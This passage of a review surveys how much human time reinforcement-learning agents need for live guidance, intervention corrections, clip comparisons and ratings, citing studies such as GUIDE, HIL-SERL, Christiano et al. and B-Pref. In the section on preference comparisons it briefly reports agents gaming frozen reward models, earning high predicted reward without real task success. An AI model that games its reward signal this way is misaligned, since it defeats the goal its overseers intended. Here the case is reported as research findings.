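| TAMER | Tetris | 9 | About 15 minutes | None needed; pieces fall slowly |
| TAMER | Mountain Car | 19 | Three runs of 20 attempts | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds |
| COACH | Wheeled robot | 1 | Under 2 minutes per behaviour | 0.2 seconds |
| Deep TAMER | Bowling | 9 | 15 minutes | 0.2 to 4 seconds |
| GUIDE | Bowling | 50 | 5 or 10 minutes | 2 seconds |
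| GUIDE | Two maze games | 50 | 10 minutes each | 1 second |

Zhang and colleagues report ten minutes of human guidance for every game in GUIDE, but Ji and Chen, who later used the same recordings, report five minutes for bowling.

The table leaves out preparation, which can take as long as the guidance. Knox and Stone told their Tetris evaluators to expect about ten minutes of practice. Their Mountain Car evaluators first drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest route.

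### Fifty untrained people

Zhang and colleagues say that most earlier studies of live feedback had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers. They recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks and paid them $20 a session. They call this the largest sample among related studies, though Warnell and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Li, Hung and Whiteson titled *A large-scale study of agents learning from human reward*.

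As well as a bowling program, the participants guided one that searched a maze for treasure and another that chased an opponent through a maze. In both maze games, the program lost a point for every step and gained ten for reaching its target. The score therefore gave no indication of which moves were promising until the program first reached its target.

GUIDE avoids this problem by adding the evaluator's score to the game's reward. If the game gives −1 either way, and the evaluator gives 0.6 for entering a new corridor and −0.5 for turning back, the totals are −0.4 and −1.5. The program can learn from that difference long before it finds any treasure. Because the total is an ordinary reward, developers can use it with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. In the original TAMER, by contrast, the program ignores the task's own reward.

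A neural network took over from the evaluator after ten minutes. The researchers set aside one in five recorded attempts to check that the network was not just memorising.

Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with two standard algorithms that learned only from the game's reward, and with an improved version of Deep TAMER that used the same amount of human time. All the methods did about equally well in bowling. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percent higher than that of the same algorithm without human feedback, and up to 50 percent higher than Deep TAMER's.

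The comparison with plain reinforcement learning is the cleaner of the two, because the main difference is the human feedback. GUIDE differs from the Deep TAMER version in its continuous scores, fixed delay and access to the game's reward, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the mouse interface.

GUIDE matched the final performance of plain reinforcement learning in half the training time. Since the runs lasted 20 minutes, ten minutes of a person's attention saved about ten minutes of computing on a desktop with one graphics card. That is a poor use of a person's time if the only aim is to reach the same performance in a simulated game, but it makes more sense when practice is expensive or nobody can write a suitable reward.

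Neither was true of these mazes. The researchers also wrote a formula that rewarded exploration until the target came into view and then rewarded getting closer to it. This formula needed no evaluators, and they treated its results as an approximate upper limit for GUIDE. All three tasks were small games in which evaluators could see at a glance how the program was doing, so the ten-minute figure is weak evidence about work that takes longer to judge.

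If each person came for one session, the 50 participants were paid $1,000 in total and provided 21 to 25 hours of guidance under GUIDE, depending on which figure for bowling is right. These figures exclude recruitment, supervision and the cognitive tests that everyone took first.

### Changing standards and fatigue

Knox and Stone guessed in 2009 that evaluators would expect more as a program improved. Ji and Chen matched clips in the GUIDE recordings that looked nearly identical but were at least 100 steps apart in one person's session. The scores for matched clips were inconsistent, and Ji and Chen gave the same explanation as Knox and Stone. The inconsistency was clearer in the maze games than in bowling.

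Rising standards would explain this, but so would lapses of attention, or reactions so slow that the software attached them to the wrong clip. The dog experiment is better evidence that standards change, because everyone judged the same step and only the dog's earlier behaviour differed.

There is less evidence about fatigue. MacGlashan and colleagues note that evaluators in several earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on. They may have been tired or seen less to correct. Tiredness can hardly explain the dog result, which came after two short walks, but people might still tire over an hour. Zhang and colleagues describe live guidance as mentally demanding and built their stand-in partly to relieve the evaluator, but ten-minute sessions are too short to show how long people can keep it up.

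Ji and Chen's method, Pref-GUIDE, tries to avoid the effects of slow drift by using the five-second comparisons described in the first section. Because the windows overlap, the 1,200 scores from ten minutes give about 10,800 different pairs. Each score appears in as many as 18 pairs, so the pairs contain much less information than 10,800 separate judgements would. Removing either the short windows or the ties for nearly equal scores led to worse programs.

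After the human guidance ended, the programs trained for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games. Ji and Chen found that for the 15 evaluators with the best cognitive test scores, reward models trained on the comparisons produced better programs than GUIDE's stand-in in all three games. Across all 50 evaluators, the new method did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game. Comparing nearby scores removes slow drift, but it doesn't help much if the person was inattentive or confused throughout.

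### Differences between evaluators

Some people are much better at training agents than others. In Knox and Stone's Mountain Car experiment, programs trained by the best five of the 19 evaluators consistently beat programs that learned alone. Those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the better of two automatic learners. Technical knowledge doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the four evaluators without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better.

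Zhang and colleagues gave their participants six short tests, including reacting to a colour change, predicting the path of a ball and rotating shapes mentally. People who scored higher overall trained more successful programs, and the tests of mental rotation and fitting shapes together were the best predictors. The strength of the relationship is unclear because the correlation coefficient printed in the paper is outside the possible range of −1 to 1. With six tests and three games, a few of the links between particular tests and games could be due to chance.

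A developer could use such tests to select evaluators. Ji and Chen instead combined everyone's feedback by voting:

1. They trained a separate reward model on each of the 50 people's comparisons.
2. For each pair of clips, every reward model voted for the clip it scored higher, or split its vote if the scores were close.
3. The share of votes became the label. If 35 models preferred clip A, 10 preferred clip B and 5 were undecided, A's share was (35 + 2.5)/50, or 75%.
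4. They trained a final reward model on these labels and used it to continue training the programs.

In all three games, voting beat plain reinforcement learning, GUIDE, and the separate reward models for each person. This held for the top 15 evaluators and for all 50, and voting nearly eliminated the difference between the two groups. In the maze games, voting even beat the researchers' own reward formula.

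The reward models of people with low test scores were on the winning side about as often as everyone else's. In the treasure game, for instance, the models of the 15 lowest scorers made up 30% of the group and cast 29.77% of the winning votes. If these people's feedback had been mostly noise, that share should have been noticeably smaller. The test scores may predict the quality of a person's feedback less well than the results for individual evaluators suggest.

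Voting improved the results, but each maze game took 500 minutes of human time, with 50 people spending ten minutes each. Ji and Chen put the total for bowling at 250 minutes. A developer who wanted one good program would have to pay for more than eight hours of guidance, unless a smaller group would do almost as well, which the experiments don't establish.

More data explains only part of the gain. A single reward model that Ji and Chen trained on everyone's feedback did better than voting in bowling but worse in both maze games. They attribute the worse results to contradictory labels on similar clips, which voting uses to measure disagreement.

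Pref-GUIDE also isn't an independent confirmation of GUIDE, because Ji and Chen used the same 50 people, the same sessions and the programs saved at the end of them. If those participants were unusual, both studies would share the problem. But reusing the data let Ji and Chen test a new method on 50 people without taking up more of the participants' time.

### Correcting physical robots

The economic case for live guidance is stronger with physical robots, which can't practise faster than real time and may break things while they learn. Recent robot studies mostly use interventions instead of scores. An operator watches the robot, takes over with a hand controller when it gets stuck or makes a mistake, then returns control to it.

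*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of this kind called HIL-SERL. The operator first spends about five minutes collecting examples to train a separate model to recognise success, then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the operator intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves.

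The researchers trained robot arms on twelve tasks, such as inserting a memory card and assembling parts of a shelf. Eleven of the tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the range given in the paper's abstract, but fitting a timing belt took six hours. Training for all twelve took nearly 24 hours. Live corrections were impractical for one task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, so the researchers used only recorded demonstrations for it. The robots succeeded in 100% of test attempts on every task, while robots trained to imitate the same amount of human data averaged 49.7%.

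Later studies often measure human effort by the intervention rate, which is the share of the robot's steps under human control. This can give a misleading idea of the time saved. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a new method reduced the average intervention rate over five tasks from 47.1% to 32.3%, and the average training time from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. Success rose from 58.0% to 82.5%. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of the time the operator spent in control:

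| | Earlier method | New method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 80.7 minutes | 63.0 minutes | 22% |
| Time in control of the robot | About 38 minutes | About 20 minutes | 46% |

If the operator has to watch throughout, the saving in paid time is 22%. The larger figure matters only if the operator can do something else between interventions, such as supervising a second robot. The same caution applies to *UniIntervene* (2026), which cut human interventions by 57% compared with HIL-SERL on five other tasks while improving average success by 8.6%.

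Interventions are also less reliable than they look. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) asked eight people experienced in operating robots remotely to supervise a simulated arm on three tasks. Over 24 training runs, they tended to take over after the robot had made no progress for a while rather than after a single bad move.

The researchers then compared each human action with that of a well-trained reference program. After a typical intervention action, the robot needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as it would have after the best action. The ratio was 1.91 for actions from full demonstrations, so people did worse when they took over partway through. About 30% of interventions left the robot further from its goal than before. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples.

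Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use interventions as hints. Their method gives a small bonus to steps the human controlled, which encourages the robot to try similar actions, but whether it keeps them depends on the task's own reward. The bonus has less influence as interventions become rarer.

They tested this on two physical tasks that need two arms. In the first, putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the operator took over 17 times, compared with 36 for the comparison method, and success rose from 0% to 50% over 30 trials. In the second, pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the share of steps under human control fell from 23.8% to 10.7%. Success rose from 30% to 70%, but over only ten trials.

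These results could depend on the operator's habits as well as on the method. The operator decides when the robot needs help, and someone who expects the new method to work may wait longer before stepping in. A fairer test would use several operators who don't know which method is running, but this would multiply the human time, since each would have to supervise every training run.

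## Experiments with people judging recorded behaviour

An evaluator who guides an agent live has to watch it the whole time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that people could instead judge a small sample of short recordings while the agent kept practising. Some of their agents learned Atari games, simple video games from around 1980, over 50 million steps. Watching that many steps at normal speed would take about 926 hours, but contractors spent about five hours per game judging the recordings.

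### How the 2017 system worked

Three processes ran in parallel, and none waited for the others:

1. The agent practised in a simulator and learned from the reward model's scores.
2. The software cut clips of one to two seconds from that practice and sent them in pairs to an evaluator.
3. The reward model trained on the evaluators' comparisons.

These experiments used a form of online collection. Evaluators compared two clips and could pick either one, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The software dropped pairs marked "can't tell". Answers took three to five seconds on average.

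Most of the evaluators were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They signed up for shifts in a spreadsheet and received a sentence or two of instructions for each task. For a simulated robot called Ant, the instructions gave first priority to standing upright and second to moving quickly to the right. Contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", evaluators made 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. The paper reports 15 minutes to five hours of human time in its introduction, but 30 minutes to five hours in its results section. Each Atari comparison used two 25-step clips, so 5,500 comparisons covered 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the agent's training. A reward model trained on the evaluators' comparisons scored the remaining steps.

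### People compared with a perfect evaluator

With 700 human comparisons, the robots nearly matched agents that had learned from the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, it beat the ordinary algorithm, which rarely overtook a car by chance and so had little to learn from, whereas people had rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

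Christiano and colleagues also used a simulated evaluator that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, where people did better. In Atari, 5,500 human comparisons often did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. People may therefore need to make 1.7 to 2 times as many comparisons as a perfect simulated evaluator. This estimate is rough because each human result comes from a single run.

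The researchers then taught behaviours that had no existing reward formula. A one-legged robot learned to backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. This time the researchers made the comparisons themselves, and they knew exactly what they wanted to see.

### Labour and computing

A footnote in the paper by Christiano and colleagues estimates that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours, or $36 of labour at the US minimum wage. A day of training on a rented machine with one graphics card cost about $25. Halving the labour would have reduced the total from $61 to $43. The paper concluded that further cuts in the number of comparisons would bring diminishing returns.

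The $36 is a hypothetical wage bill, not the contractors' actual pay, and it leaves out recruitment, instructions and supervision. At $30 an hour, the illustrative price in the first section, the same five hours would cost $150, six times as much as the computing, so using fewer comparisons would matter much more.

Clip length also affects how much human time is needed. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, so they collected about 100 times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. They found that very short clips saved no time, since people needed a while to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and they aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true.

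### Choosing clips and spreading out the judging

To choose informative pairs, the software drew ten times as many as it needed and had three reward models predict the winner of each. It kept the pairs on which their predictions differed most. In tests with simulated evaluators, this did worse than random selection on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation, because disagreement between reward models isn't the same as the value of getting an answer. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that it gave no improvement over random selection and slowed the reward model's training.

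Spreading the comparisons over the training run made a clearer difference. For the robots, people made a quarter of the comparisons on clips of the untrained agent and the rest at a falling rate, which had halved after 2 million steps. When the researchers collected every comparison at the start instead, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, a simple tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

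A reward model from a successful run can still fail when it is used to train a new agent. Ibarz and colleagues froze such models and used them to train agents from scratch. In three of the nine games, the new agents found behaviour that earned high reward from the model without earning a high game score. When feedback was collected during training, evaluators could reject such behaviour as soon as it became common. Both experiments used simulated evaluators, so human error can't explain the failures.

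### Adding demonstrations

An agent learns little from comparisons about a goal it never gets near. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require long exploration before any reward, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Ibarz and colleagues therefore began with 12 to 84 minutes of recorded play per game from an expert game tester. The agent first learned to imitate the expert and then improved through comparisons.

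The researchers tested four totals, from 1,133 to 6,800 comparisons, and assumed that a person makes 750 an hour. At that rate, the smallest total takes about an hour and a half and the largest about nine hours. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed for the same performance, even counting the time spent recording them.

The recordings could also replace some human judgements. The software paired clips of the early agent with clips of the expert and labelled the expert's clip as better, which increased the initial batch from 500 comparisons to 1,500 without more human labelling. This helped in the games that need exploration, but in Enduro, where the trained agents easily beat the expert, the demonstrations held them back.

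### Mistakes and misplaced preferences

Human evaluators in these experiments mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. If we ignore ties, the formula in the section on theory gives 0.53 to 0.71 bits per comparison at those error rates, or about 400 to 535 bits for 750 comparisons. This matches the researchers' estimate of a few hundred bits per person per hour.

To test how much the errors mattered, Ibarz and colleagues added random mistakes to simulated judgements. Error rates of 5% to 10% had little effect in most games but greatly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

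Some of the human judgements were consistent but led the agent to learn the wrong behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalised deaths, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

### Later reductions in the number of comparisons

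The learning algorithms in the 2017 system used each stretch of practice once and then discarded it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) stored all of it and recalculated its rewards every time the reward model changed. If an agent has fallen 500 times before an evaluator first rejects a clip of a fall, all 500 stored falls get a lower reward once the reward model has learned from that judgement, and the agent can learn from them without falling again. Ibarz and colleagues had also recalculated the rewards of stored experience as they reused it. PEBBLE's agents also explored on their own before the first comparison, so even the earliest clips showed varied behaviour.

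PEBBLE used 400 to 1,400 comparisons from simulated evaluators for walking and running tasks, and 2,500 to 50,000 for robot-arm tasks. At three to five seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours. Selecting pairs by uncertainty helped only on the harder tasks.

When the researchers gave the feedback themselves, 50 comparisons were enough to teach a backflip, compared with 900 in 2017. A backflip has no official score, so both figures are the number of comparisons the researchers chose to give, not a measured minimum.

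Later studies have also relied heavily on simulated evaluators. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the evaluator state how much better one clip was than the other, and trained a second model to predict some of the answers. They report up to 30% fewer human inputs, but a program calculated all of those inputs from the true reward, and real people may not grade their preferences so exactly.

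Other methods choose comparisons from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, so the agent needs no new practice. *OPRIDE* (2026) tested such a method with as few as 10 comparisons. In its human experiments on Atari games, 15 experienced players each made 50 comparisons, for a total of 750 per game. That is about a seventh of the 2017 figure, but the method also required recordings made beforehand.

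*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares results from simulated and human feedback. Over seven sets of recordings, the average score was 78.6 with a simulated evaluator and 75.5 with people. Most sets showed little difference, but in one the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, so a developer can't assume that the average drop will apply to a new task.

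### Measured time per judgement

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) reports how long each answer took in a car-racing task. The evaluator compared short clips of a car driving in a simulator trained on recorded drives. In one version, the evaluator also said whether each clip was safe, which took about half a second longer than comparing clips with ties allowed.

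| Study | Task for the evaluator | Seconds per judgement | Judgements per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Compare two clips | 3 to 5 | 720 to 1,200 |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Compare two clips | 4.8 (assumed rate) | 750 |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | Compare two clips, no ties | 7.1 | About 510 |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | Compare two clips and judge their safety | 7.9 | About 460 |
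| Kazantzidis and colleagues | Label a single moment | 1.7 | About 2,200 |

Labelling a single moment was four times as fast as making a comparison. But for the same 20 minutes of human time, comparisons produced considerably better drivers. A second evaluator's times were similar, but two people are too few to show how much speed varies.

Those two people also judged the same 600 pairs. Both skipped 172 of them, more than a quarter, often because the simulated images were faulty or the choice was unclear. Among the pairs that both answered, they disagreed on 2% when at least one clip was unsafe and 23% when both clips were safe.

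### Recorded judging beside real-time guidance

None of these studies tested live guidance and recorded comparisons on the same task. The table compares how the two methods use people's time. The figures for live guidance come from the bowling and maze experiments in the previous section.

| | Real-time guidance | Comparing recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Human minutes per agent | 5 to 15 | 35 to 58 for a simulated robot; about 300 for an Atari game |
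| Judgements per minute | About 67 key presses or 120 mouse readings | 8 to 20 |
| Must the person keep pace with the agent? | Yes | No |
| Can people share the work? | Only by taking turns, or by each guiding a separate agent | Yes |
| Can the person pause? | Only if the agent pauses or learns without feedback | Yes |
| Can others reuse the data? | Yes, after allowing for reaction delay and changing standards | Yes, though a new agent may need new comparisons |

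Sharing or pausing the work can also cause problems. Christiano and colleagues suspected that contractors working on the same Atari run had judged inconsistently. Contractors also worked at uneven rates, so some stretches of training got many comparisons and others got few. One robot's progress became irregular because a single contractor departed from the usual schedule.

Collecting judgements in occasional batches also takes a lot of calendar time. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with human feedback, people judged clips after every 12 of the run's 500 rounds of training, or about every six hours. At that pace a run lasts about ten days, although the judging takes at most nine hours.

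People judging recorded behaviour may have to wait while a computer produces the clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested an earlier method that needed over three minutes of computing to produce each new clip. The method's best agent required 102 minutes of labelling and 242 minutes of waiting. They avoided the wait by having a person drive in the simulator for five minutes, which supplied all the clips in advance.

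### Why 1,200 readings aren't more than 700 comparisons

At three to five seconds each, 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes. Live guidance in GUIDE produced about 1,200 readings in ten minutes, less than a third of that time, but the two counts measure different things.

Successive mouse readings are only half a second apart, so they mostly repeat the same opinion of the same behaviour. For estimating an average, a standard approximation gives the equivalent number of independent readings as

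n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where n is the number of readings and ρ is the correlation between one reading and the next. With an illustrative correlation of 0.9, the 1,200 readings are worth about 63 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 400. Comparisons by one evaluator aren't fully independent either, but each usually concerns a new pair of clips.

The two kinds of feedback also cover different behaviour. An evaluator who makes 700 comparisons, each between two 1.5-second clips, sees 35 minutes of behaviour drawn from the whole training run. The live readings cover the first ten minutes of the run.

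GUIDE's agents received the game's own reward in addition to human feedback, whereas the agents of Christiano and colleagues received no reward from the task and had to learn the goal from the human comparisons.

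## Studies that compare one kind of feedback with another

The bowling, maze and Atari experiments can't show whether live guidance or recorded comparisons make better use of people's time, because their tasks, agents and rewards all differed. A fair comparison keeps those the same and changes only the feedback. Researchers still have to choose how to measure the budget, whether people or a program will give the feedback, what result to score, and whether each person will try every method. Any of these choices can change which method performs best.

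### Judgements, minutes or money

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, timed people as they judged one- to two-second clips of simulated robots. On average, people made 14.03 ratings of single clips a minute, or 8.7 comparisons of two clips. In a hypothetical case where a reward model reaches the same accuracy after 400 ratings as after 300 comparisons, the ratings would take about 29 minutes at these rates and the comparisons about 34.

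| How the budget is counted | 300 comparisons | 400 ratings | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 300 | 400 | Comparisons |
| Minutes | 34.5 | 28.5 | Ratings |
| Money, at $30 an hour for everyone | $17 | $14 | Ratings |
| Money, at $60 an hour for ratings only | $17 | $29 | Comparisons |

Comparisons would do better in a study that gave both methods the same number of judgements, but ratings would do better if both were given the same amount of time. At these speeds, 400 ratings take as long as 248 comparisons, so ratings save time if it takes more than 248 comparisons to match them. The last row would apply if only specialists could rate to a consistent standard.

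### Who answers, and what to score

A simulated evaluator can answer 10,000 questions overnight and treat every method identically, but researchers can't use it to measure how long a judgement takes a person or how tiring it is. Its answers usually come from the same reward formula that the researchers later use to score the agent, so they never reflect a preference that the score leaves out.

The reward model's accuracy is the quickest result to measure because it doesn't require training a policy, but it can be a poor guide to the final behaviour. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, found only a weak relationship between how closely a reward model tracked the true reward and how well the resulting policy performed. The reward model for a simulated four-legged robot tracked the true reward closely, yet the policy fell short, while the policy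 for a simulated humanoid came close to expert level despite a worse match.

When each person tries every method, a careless evaluator affects the results for all of them. However, practice or tiredness from one session carries over into the next, so researchers need to vary the order of the methods. Using a separate group for each method avoids this problem but requires more people, because some evaluators are much better than others.

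Researchers often also change the learning algorithm along with the feedback. For example, GUIDE's advantage over Deep TAMER came from changes to the interface, delay rule and reward together.

### Ratings against comparisons

White and colleagues recruited 20 people with no experience with the tasks. Seven trained a running robot, seven a swimming one, and six taught a one-legged robot to backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes making comparisons, in random order with a ten-minute break between them.

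For the running and swimming robots, policies trained on ratings performed about as well as or better than those trained on comparisons. Participants could rate a clip only as good or bad, so a rating carried at most one bit of information, the same as a comparison. Any advantage must therefore have come largely from speed or from judging each clip on its own.

People giving ratings saved time because they watched fewer clips. They got through 14 clips a minute, while people making comparisons got through 17.4. The difference in time per judgment was largest for the running robot, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating because the paired clips often looked alike.

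Some of the evidence favoring ratings is weak. One participant's ratings produced a running robot that scored below −10, while most other runs finished above 20. The researchers then plotted results for the three best participants on each task, and ratings clearly did better. But this selects participants by the result the study was meant to measure. The backflip has no official score, so the researchers themselves judged videos of the best agents, and they preferred the one trained on ratings.

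Rating also isn't always faster than comparing. In the study of paintings described in the first section, comparing was more than twice as fast. That may be because people can quickly say which of two pictures they prefer but need longer to choose a number, whereas they can easily see whether a robot is moving well or has fallen over.

White and colleagues also tested different numbers of rating levels. One of them rated clips of the running robot on scales with two to eight levels, and scales with three to seven worked better than those with two or eight. In simulations of a two-legged walker, ratings with five or six levels worked better than comparisons. For a four-legged robot, only ratings with two or three levels did. The researchers suggest that the evenly spaced boundaries between levels may have suited one task better than the other.

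Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, kept the ratings and changed how the reward model learns from them. White and colleagues' method pushes all clips with the same rating towards the middle of a band of scores. The new method, R4, uses only the order:

1. The program draws one clip from each rating level.
2. The reward model predicts a total score for each clip, and the program ranks the clips by those scores.
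3. The penalty is the average squared difference between each clip's predicted rank and its human rating.

If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The penalty is zero when the order is right. In practice, the program uses ranks that can be fractions, so that training can reduce the penalty gradually.

Eight people tested R4 in sessions of about an hour. Seven each rated 159 clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, and six each rated 115 clips of a hopping robot. The researchers trained reward models on 100 of each person's ratings per task. With R4, the hopping robot's average final score was 1,410, compared with 724 for the earlier method. The arm also scored higher with R4, at −27.7 compared with −44.6.

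Both methods learned from the same ratings, so differences in human effort can't explain the result. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether ratings are better than comparisons. Seven of the eight participants had a background in computing, so they weren't typical evaluators.

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4, which learns from ratings, against three comparison methods with simulated evaluators. R4 matched or beat them on all six tasks. Every method received the same number of judgements, although each comparison requires watching two clips. However, a rating can also carry more information. A perfect evaluator who sorts clips evenly into six levels conveys up to 2.6 bits per rating, while a comparison conveys at most one. People can't rate that precisely, so the advantage of ratings might be smaller with human evaluators.

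### Simulated evaluators that make mistakes

Human evaluators make mistakes, lose track and see no difference between some clips. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of tests with a simulated evaluator that has one of these weaknesses at a time. The evaluator's choices start from the Bradley-Terry model, where a clip's score is its total reward multiplied by β, the rationality coefficient. β sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better clip, from choosing at random when β = 0 to always being right when β is very large. The table shows how different evaluators would judge two pairs of clips. The thresholds for ties and skips are illustrative.

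| Evaluator | Rule | A earns 12, B earns 10 | A earns 20, B earns 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the higher total | A | A |
| Random error | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 | A, 88% of the time | A, over 99.99% of the time |
| Mistakes | Reverses 10% of perfect answers | A, 90% of the time | A, 90% of the time |
| Ties | Calls a tie if the totals are within 3 | Tie | A |
| Skips | Gives no answer if both totals are below 15 | No answer | A |

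Another evaluator is short-sighted and gives more weight to the end of a clip. It multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 once for every later step in the clip. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight, so the evaluator can prefer a robot that stumbles first and recovers over one that walks well and then stumbles.

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms often performed poorly when the evaluator made random errors. Ties and skipped pairs did much less harm, and on the four-legged robot they led to better results than a perfect evaluator who always chose a winner. This is a reason to let people call a tie or skip a pair, though real evaluators have several weaknesses at once and B-Pref didn't test them in combination.

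### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They tested ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, along with two less familiar kinds of feedback. A description gives a score to a whole group of similar situations and actions, such as leaning far forward while pushing off. A descriptive preference indicates which of two such groups is better.

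The researchers generated 10,000 items of each kind of feedback for ten simulated tasks, covering walking robots, a robot arm and driving. They drew the recorded behaviour from agents at many stages of training. Expert agents supplied the demonstrations and corrections, and a program calculated the other kinds from the true reward.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best policies, but demonstrations were best for the swimming robot. Across the tasks, at least one other kind of feedback matched or beat comparisons. Averaging the reward models from all six kinds of feedback did as well as the best single kind for a running robot but gave little or no benefit for a two-legged walker.

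The same number of items would take very different amounts of human work depending on the type of feedback. At the speeds White and colleagues measured, 10,000 ratings would take 12 hours and 10,000 comparisons would take 19 hours. If we assume 30 seconds per demonstration for illustration, 10,000 demonstrations would take 83 hours. Nobody can give a figure for descriptions, because the program averaged the true reward over each group, whereas a person would have to understand what the group had in common and then give it a numerical value. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

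They also added errors of comparable size to each kind of feedback. The errors did more harm to ratings and comparisons than to descriptions. Moderate errors sometimes improved the final policy, especially with corrections, perhaps because they stopped the reward model from relying too heavily on tiny differences. But people probably don't make equally large errors with every kind of feedback.

### How reliable people are with each kind

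Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated reliability separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops, in which a person chooses when to halt a robot. They expressed reliability as the coefficient β, which B-Pref also uses. To estimate it, they told a person the goal, collected feedback, and found the value of β that made that person's feedback most likely. Many earlier studies had set β to 1 for every kind of feedback.

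Overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose someone mistakenly picks a clip that is one point worse. With β = 1, the learning program assigns this mistake a probability of 27%, so the choice is only mild evidence against the true reward. With β = 10, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake nearly rules out the true reward.

In simulations, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback when people were very reliable, and comparisons were better when people were unreliable. A demonstration is a choice among all possible routes, and an unreliable person can easily pick one that reveals little about the goal. With a comparison, the program can pick two routes so that the person's choice between them would settle an important question.

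Seven people then gave 25 comparisons and 25 demonstrations each in a simple navigation game. Fitting β made little difference for comparisons, because people's answers were nearly perfect. It helped with demonstrations, and it helped especially when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. The researchers had deliberately made demonstrations harder by making the controls slippery, so the study isn't evidence that people are generally worse at demonstrating.

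The program in Ghosal and colleagues' study requested whichever kind of feedback was likely to be most informative, regardless of how long an answer would take. If a demonstration conveyed twice as much information as a comparison but took five times as long, this rule would still select the demonstration. The researchers leave accounting for time and mental effort to future work.

### How far people and simulations differ

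In the experiments in the previous section, training took up to about twice as many comparisons from people as from a perfect simulated evaluator. Agents that learned from fixed recordings usually did almost as well with human feedback as with simulated feedback. Kharyal and colleagues found only a small gap between training the robot arm on human ratings and training it on simulated ones.

The small gap is surprising, because people's ratings looked quite different from the simulated evaluator's. People used from four to 12 levels, and some used a level for only one clip. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar official scores, which the simulated evaluator would have rated alike. The ratings apparently ordered the clips consistently enough for the robot to learn the task.

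Simulations can estimate how many judgements a simple robot task needs, perhaps to within a factor of two. These tasks all had an official score and used short clips. There is less reason to trust a simulation of a task where people disagree about the goal. None of the simulations measured human time.

*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents software for collecting several kinds of feedback under the same conditions, which researchers need if they want to replace simulated answers with human ones. People can rate clips with a slider, drag them into order, correct an action, demonstrate the task or highlight part of an image. The researcher chooses which options to switch on.

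RLHF-Blender stores all answers in one format, with the time and an identifier for each evaluator, so a researcher could calculate minutes per judgement for every kind of feedback. It can also show everyone the same recordings, or ask one person about the same clip twice to measure consistency. Its developers hadn't yet run a large study with it when they published the paper.

### Measuring effort

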